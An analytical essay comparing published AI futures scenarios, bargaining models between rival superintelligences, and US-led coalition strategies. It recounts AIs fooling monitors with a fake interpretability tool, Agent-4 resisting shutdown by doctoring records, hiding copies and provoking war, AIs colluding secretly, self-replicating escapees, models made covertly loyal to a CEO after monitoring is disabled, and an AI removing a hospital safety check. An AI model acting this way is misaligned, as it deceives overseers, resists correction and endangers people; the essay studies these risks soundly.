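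But the stronger side might take its share and come back later for the rest. Human states face the same problem, and signing a treaty doesn't solve it. In an appendix on coordination, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that superintelligences could jointly design an agent whose goal is to enforce the treaty. Each side would then replace its old chips, in batches, with new ones that run only that agent.

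Their example is a side that breaks the treaty when the exchange is 30 percent complete. It has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that now runs the new AI, and all of its adversary's infrastructure as well. If the sides are equal, and each starts with one unit of computing power, the defector commands

1 − 0.3 = 0.7

and faces

1 + 0.3 = 1.3

so it is outnumbered nearly two to one. The two sides don't have to find every old chip, either. Once most of a country's chips run the new AI, that AI will itself hunt for hidden data centres, and attacking the other country would mean winning a civil war first.

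In the slowdown ending the sides are far from equal, though, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't work through that case. The following sums are an added illustration. Let *k* be the stronger side's computing power as a multiple of the weaker side's, and *r* the share of its chips that the stronger side has replaced. If it defects, it commands *k*(1 − *r*) and faces *kr* + 1, so it still has the larger force as long as

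*r* < (*k* − 1) / 2*k*

With a fivefold advantage in computing power, the limit is 40 percent. The United States would then have 3 units on its side and 3 against it. Before that point, it could still win by defecting. In the race ending, OpenBrain has about twice DeepCent's computing power, so the limit is 25 percent.

The sums also assume that the new chips can fight back. They sit in the defector's own buildings and run on its electricity, so it might cut their power before attacking. It would then face only the other country, and the limits would be much higher:

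| Stronger side's advantage | Share it must replace before defecting leaves it outnumbered | The same, if it can switch off its new chips first |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any share | Any share |
| 2 to 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 to 1 | 40% | 80% |

For much of the exchange, the treaty can't restrain the stronger side by force. This is less alarming because that side's position gets worse with every batch, so if it meant to attack, it would do better to attack at the start. The United States starts with 5 units against China's 1. With 30 percent of the chips replaced and the replacements running, it has 3.5 against 2.5.

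The order of replacement could also help. In the story, the two countries upgrade in step and plan to finish together. That works for equal powers, but with a fivefold gap the United States could replace the first 40 percent of its chips before China replaced any. The countries can also start with their most important chips, as Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest, so that defecting would hurt a country earlier in the process than a simple count of chips implies.

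A flaw in Consensus-1 would be much worse than an open breach. Suppose two sides with one unit of chips each have replaced 30 percent of them, and one side has secretly made the new AI loyal to itself. That side now controls all of its own chips and 30 percent of its rival's, or 1.3 units against 0.7. Although the exchange was meant to protect the honest side, each new batch it installs gives its rival control of more of its chips.

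Each AI therefore has to be able to inspect the design and find any trick in it. Two equally capable AIs could plausibly do this, but in the race ending Agent-5 is well ahead of DeepCent-2. It has already fooled OpenBrain with a fake tool that gives correct readings in every test but wrongly reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. It is not clear why DeepCent-2 would be safe from a similar trick. If DeepCent-2 were fooled, Consensus-1 would be a victory for Agent-5 that only looked like a compromise, and the story would be closer to the single-AI takeovers than it appears.

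### Counting the powers

Both endings finish with one enforcer, but they get different counts for AI systems and for the people who command them.

| What is counted | Race ending, 2028 | Race ending, 2030 | Slowdown ending, mid-2028 | Slowdown ending, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that act | Two, secretly allied | One, Consensus-1 | Two, then a bargain between them | Several, all bound by the treaty |
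| People or bodies that command them | Two governments, increasingly in name only | None | The Oversight Committee; China's leaders in name only | The committee, or whoever it has handed power to |
| Bodies that can enforce rules on everyone | None | Consensus-1 | None | Consensus-1 for the treaty; a US-controlled government on Earth |

By 2030 in the race ending of AI 2027, a single AI is in control, nobody commands it, and it can enforce whatever it likes. It is a singleton under Bostrom's definition. The agreement between the two AIs that led to it was also a singleton, provided they could enforce it.

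In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 still has its property in space, and successors of Safer-4 advise people on their phones. But Consensus-1 puts a single set of rules ahead of any order from a human. On matters the treaty covers, Consensus-1 outranks even the committee that approved it. This hardly limits what the committee can do on Earth, since DeepCent-2 gave up its interest there, but it would limit the committee if it ever wanted DeepCent-2's property in space.

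The committee could count as one commander or as many. After the American companies merge, it has ten to twenty members, and the full committee must approve changes to the Spec, the written rules that OpenBrain trains its AIs to follow. Its formally approved orders outrank those of any single leader. All the members, with their staff and their own AI assistants, can read the records of everyone's conversations with the models, which makes it hard to get the models' help in plotting against a colleague.

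These rules matter in the 2028 election. The Vice President is running, and Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. But the members support different candidates, and each would see if another secretly asked it for help. After an argument, they give both parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because someone might go to the press. The Vice President's opponent wants to give Congress control of the AI, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. The Vice President wins.

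In an appendix titled "So who rules the future?", Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this arrangement can't last. Sooner or later the public will understand how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee will then have to either give up its power or use the AIs to end democracy, perhaps after purging some of its own members.

The committee's control might give way because some members would prefer a world where power is widely shared, and could warn Congress if others were plotting. Congress would be helpless against a united committee backed by every AI. If the committee were divided, neither faction could use the AIs against the other, and Congress would have some influence. Power could then spread to Congress and eventually back to voters.

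On the other side, some members may want to rule. Others may have committed crimes that a superintelligent investigator would uncover if they lost control. The AI could also offer them a nearly riskless way to keep power without violence, leaving elections in place for show. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the struggle would most likely be over by the end of 2028. By 2030 the members would know who had won, even if nobody outside did.

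Bostrom's example of conspirators who keep shutting one another out fits this committee. In a committee of twenty, eleven members could push out the other nine, and six of those eleven could then push out the other five. Rulers who rely on people eventually have to stop because they need allies to run the country, but according to another appendix, a ruler with loyal AIs could replace even the supporters who helped in the takeover. Only the shared records and the rule about changing the Spec therefore keep the number of commanders from shrinking towards one.

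The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario labels the end of this branch "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" and adds that the committee uses its power largely for the good of the world. In a post about the group's later work, Rodriguez and Cox wrote that *AI 2027* ended in human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". "Irreversible" goes further than the appendix, which calls both futures plausible. The word is fair if the committee decides to keep its power, because Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that it could then keep it indefinitely.

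A blogger complained in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, an exchange on LessWrong, that the scenario badly underplays a company's path to world domination. A defender replied that the scenario has appendices on power grabs and on who rules. The main story also shows committee members fantasizing about taking over the world. But it ends with rockets launching and a new age dawning, and a reader who skips the appendices could easily miss that the human government in this age may be a permanent dictatorship.

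### What both endings need

Both endings depend on there being only two AIs whose agreement matters, and therefore on a single dominant American company. Max Harms, who wrote the commentary that MIRI published, thought the idea of one dominant company was very wrong. He expected OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to stay close together, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal secrets. The AI Futures Project itself saw several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and retold the story with closer rivals.

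A joint successor would still be possible with more companies, but it would need to serve more sets of goals, and any AI left out of the bargain could oppose it. Harms also expected Agent-4 to escape from its data centres as a precaution, since it would have read *AI 2027* and seen what happens to it in the slowdown ending. He suggested that India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might gladly take it in. A copy of Agent-4 in a third country would have no part in a treaty about American and Chinese chips. According to the scenario, about a fifth of the world's AI computing power belongs to neither country, twice China's share.

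The agreement also requires someone who knows how to build goals into a superintelligence reliably. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that whoever can make a superintelligence follow its Spec can also make it follow a treaty. They accept that this is impossible today but expect it to become easy once researchers have solved alignment. Harms, who disputes much else, agrees that superintelligences could probably design a successor that divides resources fairly.

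In the race ending, the AIs learn how to make a new AI loyal but the humans don't. In the slowdown ending, the humans learn too, in about three months. If this turned out to be very hard for everyone, neither ending would follow. Agent-4 couldn't make Agent-5 loyal, and no AI would trust Consensus-1 with its future, so the rival AIs might remain rivals or fight.

The hardware has to be trustworthy as well. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a version in which each chip sits in a sealed box with a device that reports what the chip is doing, and each country helps design and inspect the other's boxes. They assume that both countries will hide some computers anyway. A hidden site with 5 percent of the old computing power could do research only about 5 percent as fast, so it would fall behind the big monitored sites. Harms expected much more cheating, with both countries secretly continuing their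 research while appearing to cooperate. That cheating would be most dangerous early in the exchange, before the new AI ran enough of either country to look for it.

The slowdown ending also requires the aligned AI to be the stronger one. The LessWrong blogger objected that Chinese AI in the story is always misaligned and only American AI might not be, which makes safety and an American victory the same thing. The defender answered that what matters is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, and that DeepCent would probably have made the same mistakes if it had been ahead.

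If China had solved alignment instead of the United States, while holding a tenth of the world's computing power, its AI would have been the weaker party in the bargain, and the misaligned American AI would have taken most of the resources. Humanity's share might still have been enormous, given how much there is in space, but it would have depended on the stronger AI's willingness to leave Earth alone. DeepCent-2 is willing to do so because its wishes happen to be easy to satisfy elsewhere. An AI that wanted Earth's factories and power plants right away would have been much harder to make a deal with.

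Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* aims to predict accurately and is "not a recommendation or exhortation," a warning they repeated in two appendices. They think voting to slow down is better than voting to race, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in either ending, and they consider the slowdown ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic. They described that ending as their best guess at how people could muddle through with luck and with decent people winning the power struggles. They wrote that several AI companies, notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it.

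The group itself recommends the US–China deal in *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the deal would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

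## The AI 2027 story retold with closer rivals

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written mainly by Steven Veld and published by the AI Futures Project in early 2026, retells the AI 2027 story with three American companies within a month of one another and an Agent-4 that resists shutdown. It still ends with rival AIs dividing up space and building a Consensus-1 to enforce the division, but this time humans get only a quarter of space.

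### What else changed

Veld also made three smaller changes. Alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AIs' powers of persuasion matter more. These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of the closer race.

The most important product of the closer race is Elara-3, a mostly trustworthy AI built by Elaris Labs, one of OpenBrain's two rivals. Veld argued that more companies means more variety among AIs, which raises both the chance that at least one is aligned and the chance that at least one isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 10 percent chance of success, independent of the others. With three companies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 percent. But if alignment were easier and each company's chance were 30 percent, a single company would be more likely to succeed than those three combined. Veld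 changed both the number of companies and the difficulty of alignment, and wrote that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

The government's competence has the same problem. In the story, competition pushes companies to release powerful models early. One model, Neuro-2, speeds up a hospital's medicine-dispensing software by removing a safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. Public anger over the deaths and over lost jobs prepares the government to take the warnings about Agent-4 seriously. Early releases might make real governments take AI risks more seriously too, but Veld had already assumed a government that responds well.

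The closer race doesn't last long, either. Elaris absorbs the third company, NeuroMorph, in October 2027, and in November the President makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris. That leaves one leading American project, as in the original's slowdown ending. Agent-4 keeps the number of powers up by resisting removal.

### How Agent-4 survives

Agent-4 expects the shutdown. A copy that escaped alone would have few chips and no allies, so Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal copies of it. DeepCent's own AI, Deep-1, already runs most of that company's research and is misaligned too. It secretly talks to the stolen copies and decides to cooperate with them. The two AIs mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout DeepCent's operations, and Deep-1 learns so much that the company renames it Deep-2. They have no treaty at this stage, but each keeps cooperating because neither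 could seize power alone.

The US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has doctored its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, but the President still orders Agent-4 shut down. DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4. By then Agent-4 has hidden other copies on cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud services. In November it posts itself online for anyone to download and writes to leaders in several dozen countries, offering to protect them from American domination.

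Washington threatens sanctions against any country that hosts Agent-4. It also offers 15 percent of America's AI computing power to countries that let inspectors search their data centres, and gives its closest allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, turn down the offer and start using Agent-4.

By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control weapons in many countries, openly or through hidden flaws in the software, and terrorist groups are making viruses for them. The two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at 10 percent. Waiting would lower that chance, because the United States has far more chips and Elara-3 will soon surpass them. They try to turn the crisis into a world war. Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United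 States keeps going. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further.

With a world war now unlikely, Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer Elara-3 a deal: they will leave Earth alone in return for most of space. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government. Elara-3 reports the full deal to the White House, while other governments hear only about an arms control treaty.

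### What each side could get by fighting

The standard way to analyze such a deal comes from the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, who asked why rational states ever fight when war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, A gets *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a war and B gets 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore do better with any peaceful deal that gives A a share *x* where

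*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Such a deal exists as long as war would destroy something of value. In the invented example of Safer-4 and DeepCent-2, it would give Safer-4 a share between 75 and 85 percent. The model assumes that the prize can be divided, which is safe to assume of outer space, and that neither side seeks risk for its own sake.

Now let A be Agent-4 and Deep-2 together. Their chance of winning is 0.10 and their share of the deal is 0.75. For the human side to accept,

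0.10 + *c*<sub>B</sub> ≥ 0.75

so *c*<sub>B</sub> has to be at least 0.65. Avoiding the war must be worth as much to humans as 65 percent of everything at stake. Otherwise they should fight, since a 90 percent chance of the whole prize would be better than a certain quarter of it.

Even 65 percent is the bare minimum, at which the misaligned AIs get all the benefit of avoiding war and humans get none. If the two sides shared that benefit equally, *x* would fall in the middle of the range. The war would then have to cost humans 130 percent of the prize, even if it cost the AIs nothing. The requirement is lower if Elara-3 thinks its opponents are stronger than they do:

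| Elara-3's estimate of the misaligned AIs' chance of winning | Least that war must cost humans, as a share of the prize | The same, if both sides benefit equally from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 130% |
| 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 35% | 70% |

Elara-3 might well overestimate Agent-4 and Deep-2. The 10 percent is their private figure, and they would gain by exaggerating it. A commenter on the post for the AI Futures Project pointed out that they would have to prove their strength to Elara-3 while hiding the weapons behind that strength. Fearon described a similar problem for Japan in 1904. Its leaders knew their army was better than Russia thought, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

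### Is three quarters too much?

Veld gave two reasons why the misaligned AIs were getting more than their strength would justify. Elara-3 hates the death and destruction a war would bring, and, like the people it represents, it would rather have a smaller share for certain than risk losing everything.

The aversion to conflict could explain a very large *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to how much a side values winning, so a side that cares little about the prize has a high cost even if the war would probably do little damage. Here the prize is mostly distant galaxies, and the war might involve engineered plagues. Someone who cares far more about the people now on Earth than about the galaxies could easily put the cost at 65 or 130 percent of the prize's value.

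Risk aversion alone could be enough, but only for people with certain values. If we ignore the damage from war, a guaranteed quarter of the universe is better than a 90 percent chance of all of it only if the quarter is worth more than 90 percent as much as the whole. If you want a good life for your descendants, a quarter is probably plenty, but if you want as many flourishing lives as the universe can hold, taking the quarter means giving up three quarters of them to avoid a 10 percent risk.

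These reasons explain why humans might be willing to give up so much, but not why they have to. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would get a tenth of the universe on average from war, before counting their own losses. Elara-3 could have offered them twice that, 20 percent, and they should have accepted because Veld made them close to risk-neutral. Veld explained that they are ready to fight because they expect the United States to make them irrelevant if they wait. That makes their threat believable if they would otherwise get nothing, but much less so if they would otherwise get a fifth of the universe.

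They could get more if they could bind themselves to refuse a low offer. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggested that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. But Veld doesn't describe such a commitment here, and Elara-3 might be able to make commitments too. The model therefore allows a deal of this kind but gives little reason to expect these particular shares.

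The human side would be in a much better position if the attitudes to risk were reversed. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. A misaligned AI with that preference might accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that would probably fail. If an AI valued resources by their square root, for instance, it would value a 10 percent chance of getting all of space the same as a certain 1 percent of it. The training would help only if it worked on an AI whose other goals had come out wrong.

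### Making the deal last

Agreeing on shares isn't enough, because the United States is getting stronger. Once Elara-3 is far ahead, it could take everything back. Fearon showed that this kind of shift can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is. The declining side attacks early because it expects to be offered a much worse peace later, and the rising side can't reliably promise to be generous. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in a range of such cases, and an AI takeoff would be an extreme shift of this kind.

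In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that AIs and humans are especially likely to face such commitment problems and to misjudge each other's strength. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a similar problem in which the AI is the party gaining power. Without a binding commitment, the parties strike a new bargain after the AI has become stronger.

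As in *AI 2027*, the long-term solution in Veld's story is Consensus-1, which the AIs install on new chips. But making enough chips takes nearly a year, and the balance of power could change completely in that time. To prevent this, the treaty requires countries to turn off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Fearon had noted that a rising state may be wise to limit its own growth to avoid being attacked, and the United States does so here on an enormous scale. The economy is in disarray for months, and the plan works only if hidden computing power stays below about 5 percent of the total.

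The reader who doubted that the AIs could prove their strength also asked why other countries would sign. Those countries know nothing about Consensus-1's secret purpose and might wonder why America is giving up its lead. Veld thought they would sign because they believe the treaty is narrower than it is, and because their main alternative is war. Some of them later suffer for signing, when Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes and a US-led world government takes over.

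Veld was surprised to end up so close to the original. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. Since he had taken Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, he couldn't tell whether the similarity reflected how the world works or his own lack of imagination. He also thought it plausible that the treaty would collapse into a world war, and he chose the version where the treaty holds, largely because it was easier to model. So the return of Consensus-1 is only weak evidence that rival AIs would tend to build such a system.

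In comments added to the post, Daniel Kokotajlo admitted it was a flaw in *AI 2027* that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down. He found Veld's sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. An American victory would have left one power in charge with no need for a bargain.

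### A secret ruler and two half-worlds

Veld's story has too many powers for anyone to win outright. Alex Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, instead kept OpenBrain's commanding lead and put one man in control of it. He assumed that developers can give AIs the goals they want but that checking those goals is harder, so tampering goes unnoticed. He acknowledged that these assumptions are in tension, since it is hard to be sure you have instilled a goal you can't check.

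In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government is about to push him aside. He has private access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of what he asks. He gets some compliant employees to switch off the company's monitoring, supposedly to help him look for spies, and the AI then trains OpenBrain's models to be secretly loyal to him. Agent-4 passes this loyalty on to Agent-5. When the government sets up an Oversight Committee that includes him, the other members think they share control of the AI and don't know that it is loyal to him.

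The chief executive then has the government close down his American rivals, much as in the slowdown ending. The rivals insist on testing Agent-5 with their own AIs, but it is now too capable for them to catch. A friendly president makes him an adviser, and real authority gradually passes to him without the need for a military coup.

This gives him sole command of the American AI, but he doesn't rule the world. China still has its own, weaker superintelligence, and its diplomats negotiate with him over how to divide Earth and space. Kastner thought a complete world takeover might be more likely if Agent-5 were much stronger than the Chinese AI and defences were weak. Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive becomes dictator, provided that AIs don't take over.

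Kastner expected such a plot to be harder if several companies stayed close in capability, so the start of Veld's story offers some protection. The mergers later that year remove most of it. By December, a secret loyalty in Elara-3 would give the plotter control of the whole American project, and no equally capable American AI would exist to expose it. The plotter would also be taking a risk, because a loyal AI looks the same from outside as one that is using him and will turn on him later.

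In Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), another variation on *AI 2027*, AIs start escaping much earlier. In mid-2026 someone releases a model that can copy itself across rented computers, and by November about 100,000 copies are running outside anyone's control. About 70 percent of them are trying to earn money, 20 percent are waging cyberwarfare and 3 percent have destructive goals. After Agent-2 leaks in early 2027, the total rises to around a million and OpenBrain's lead shrinks to two months.

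These early escapees are too weak to take over, but the constant trouble they cause gives governments a lasting reason to cooperate. Agent-4 breaks out in October 2027, after discovering the plan to replace it with a safer model. In a preparatory post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, Ånestrand expected Agent-4 to lie low while building Agent-5, because an open attack might make governments shut down the world's AI chips.

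The threat pushes the United States and China into closer cooperation, and the world settles into two balanced "half-worlds" that expand into the solar system together. Superintelligent AIs bound by a treaty oversee both. If those AIs can overrule either half, this world is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though its two governments are equally strong.

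## A US-led coalition wins the race

In most of the scenarios so far, governments react to what AI companies and their systems have already done. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead give governments the main role. In their scenario, the United States and its allies build powerful AI well before China does and use that lead to gain military superiority. They then offer everyone else a share of the benefits in return for accepting their rules. The AIs follow instructions, and the alliance becomes the dominant power.

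### How long the lead has to be

Aschenbrenner's main historical example in *Situational Awareness* is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the one-sided result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

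He expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than ten years. Let *s* be the number of years of ordinary progress that the leader makes in one year, and *L* its lead in years. The technological gap, in years, is then roughly

gap = *s* × *L*

At a century per decade, *s* is 10, and a lead of two to three years opens a gap as wide as the one in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thought that "a year or two or three" could be enough. Shorter leads need faster progress:

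| Lead | Years of military progress per year needed for a 20- to 30-year gap |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 to 10 |
| 2 years | 10 to 15 |
| 1 year | 20 to 30 |
| 3 months | 80 to 120 |

Actual leads are near the bottom of this table. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper built around two scenarios, put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. With *s* at 10, a four-month lead amounts to about three years of technology, far less than the coalition's lead over Iraq. Aschenbrenner argued separately that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The leading side might then shut down the other's forces by hacking alone, before anyone had built new weapons.

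The formula also counts only inventions, but armies fight with weapons that factories have already made. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to make billions of drones. But he also pointed out that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. A country that builds that fast might turn designs into weapons faster, even if it gets the designs later.

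Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could find even the quietest submarines, sabotage missiles with mouse-sized drones, and mass-produce interceptors. These methods would have to work almost perfectly, because even a few surviving missiles might deter the coalition from dictating terms.

The coalition also needs its lead for safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months to make sure its AI was under control, while a two-month lead would leave it no time to pause. But pausing shortens the lead. With *s* at 10, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of technology, and the 18 months left after the pause are worth 15, which is below the Gulf War range.

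### The government project and the offer

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* (chapter IV, "The Project") that the US government would be running some form of AGI (artificial general intelligence) project by 2027 or 2028, and he didn't expect private companies to win this race on their own. AGI is AI that can do practically all the mental work people can. In his scenario, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture that dealt with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips.

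He called this mainly a prediction, but he also argued that it was the only sane option. He thought that a startup couldn't keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should have sole command of something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal.

The project would come with two sets of international agreements. The first, with close allies, would resemble the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it on anyone without each other's consent. Aschenbrenner wanted to include Britain and the rest of NATO, along with Japan and South Korea. These allies would contribute talent, chips and industry, and act as a check on how the United States used its power.

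The coalition would offer all other countries, including non-democracies, a deal modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. They would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition wouldn't attack them with it. In return, they would give up building their own and accept limits on technology with military uses.

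China would get its offer only once it was clear that the United States would win. The terms would include a guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs. Aschenbrenner saw little hope for an earlier treaty, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. By contrast, the nuclear treaties of the 1980s left both sides with thousands of warheads, so a little cheating wouldn't have changed much.

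### The entente strategy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about medicine and prosperity, but a short passage on geopolitics proposes an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its rivals' access to chips and the machines that make them. It uses military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and offers a growing number of them a share in the benefits of AI if they support its efforts to promote democracy. Its remaining rivals become isolated and eventually decide that they would be better off accepting the offer too. Amodei called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

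China's leaders would find this bargain harder to accept than Aschenbrenner's, which would let them go on governing as they like, because Amodei's coalition exists partly to spread democracy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later made it explicit that members would have to reject AI-powered repression.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a looser version of the case in *The Washington Post* in July 2024. He wrote that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarians, with no third option. He called for better security, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and investment, and new international norms. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cited the op-ed alongside Aschenbrenner and Amodei as support for an effort like the Manhattan Project. That overstates his position, since Altman didn't propose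 a merged project or describe how the losing side would agree to terms. OpenAI also hosts a paper on international security that likens the effects of AI to the first years of the Cold War, which neither side won quickly.

### How the plan has changed since 2024

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the actors most likely to seize power with AI. China's Communist Party came first and democracies with advanced AI second, and the list also included AI companies, including his own. He still wanted a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies, but he ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home and worried that an army of drones might have too few "fingers on the button."

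Amodei also argued that a balance of power between AI-armed states wouldn't by itself protect people from dictatorship. The world could settle into rival blocs like those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each too strong for the others to conquer and each free to repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the coalition has become looser. Its members share chips freely among themselves and defend one another, but each keeps full authority over its own affairs. It starts with democracies and admits others that meet its standards, and Amodei would ideally like the whole world to join.

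In its 2026 paper, Anthropic calls the word "race" misleading because there is no finish line, only a continuing contest for advantage. By contrast, Aschenbrenner's forecasts all lead up to a single decisive event, as Dubach (2026) observes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. In Anthropic's better scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. This gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI safety, but China still has its own AI, government and nuclear weapons.

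The proposed way to gain that lead is to control computing power. Chhabra (2025), presenting Anthropic's position to the Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor that policy could control. By one estimate in the 2026 paper, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese companies stayed close to American ones by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and using *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic expected that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

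How much time is that worth? MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that the effective computing power used to train the best models was growing more than tenfold a year, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. If China had an eleventh as much and grew at the same tenfold rate, it would reach America's current position in

log 11 / log 10 ≈ 1.04 years

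or a little over 12 months. They also put growth at more than 30-fold a year once later improvements to a trained model are included, and at that rate the delay would be about eight months. These are rough sums, and they assume that China keeps up in algorithms. They put the lead at or below the bottom of Anthropic's range, which by Aschenbrenner's own reasoning would make it worth around ten years of military technology at most, unless progress was faster than a century per decade.

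The people making these arguments have money at stake. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder reported that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. But Amodei has also asked for mandatory testing that would let the government block his own company's models. These financial interests are a good reason to check the companies' numbers, but they don't affect whether a 12-month lead is decisive.

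### One power outside, several inside

The coalition looks like a single power to outsiders and like several to its members. The three versions also differ in how much the coalition can enforce:

| What is counted | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Amodei, 2026 | Anthropic's better scenario for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that act | Millions, then billions of agents | Tens of millions of copies of a model | Models from a small number of labs |
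| People or bodies that command them | One American chain of command, with some say for close allies | Sovereign states and regulated companies | Several American companies, under US law |
| Bodies that can enforce rules on everyone | The US-led coalition | The coalition, if everyone joins or it becomes strong enough | None |

If Aschenbrenner's coalition can stop every other state from building superintelligence, it is a singleton in Bostrom's sense. This holds even if it leaves China's domestic affairs alone, because a singleton can limit itself to security. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* puts a US-led government over the whole planet. Amodei's coalition would become a singleton if the whole world joined and the members could enforce its rules on one another, much like the well-enforced treaty in Bostrom's definition. Anthropic's scenario still has at least two powers, one of them well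 ahead.

These writers say little about how many independent AIs there would be. Aschenbrenner described a hundred million AGIs automating AI research. Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with a population of a hundred million, ten million of them working on military strategy and another ten million designing weapons. It matters whether these are copies of one model, because if the companies merged and kept only their best model, the strategists and weapons designers would share any hidden flaw in its goals. If several labs kept competing, as in Anthropic's scenario, the coalition would at least have other models to check each one with.

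### If nobody can control the AI

The plan assumes that the winner's AI will obey. Tegmark, whose story about Prometheus rests on the same assumption, called the strategy an "entente delusion" in a LessWrong post soon after Amodei's essay came out. He argued that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the first country to build one would lose to it, along with everyone else. He wanted the United States and China each to impose binding safety standards for their own protection and build AI tools that people can control.

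Amodei has since replied to this kind of argument, without naming Tegmark. He thinks misalignment is a real danger but not inevitable, and that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple for anyone to suppress. If democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. Denying those states chips for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build AI more carefully.

This reply works if researchers can learn to control superintelligence before the buffer runs out. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, they need about three months, so a two-year lead would be ample. If they needed ten years, none of the leads discussed here would be long enough. The coalition would eventually have to choose between using an AI it couldn't trust and letting China catch up, and Tegmark's objection would apply to either choice.

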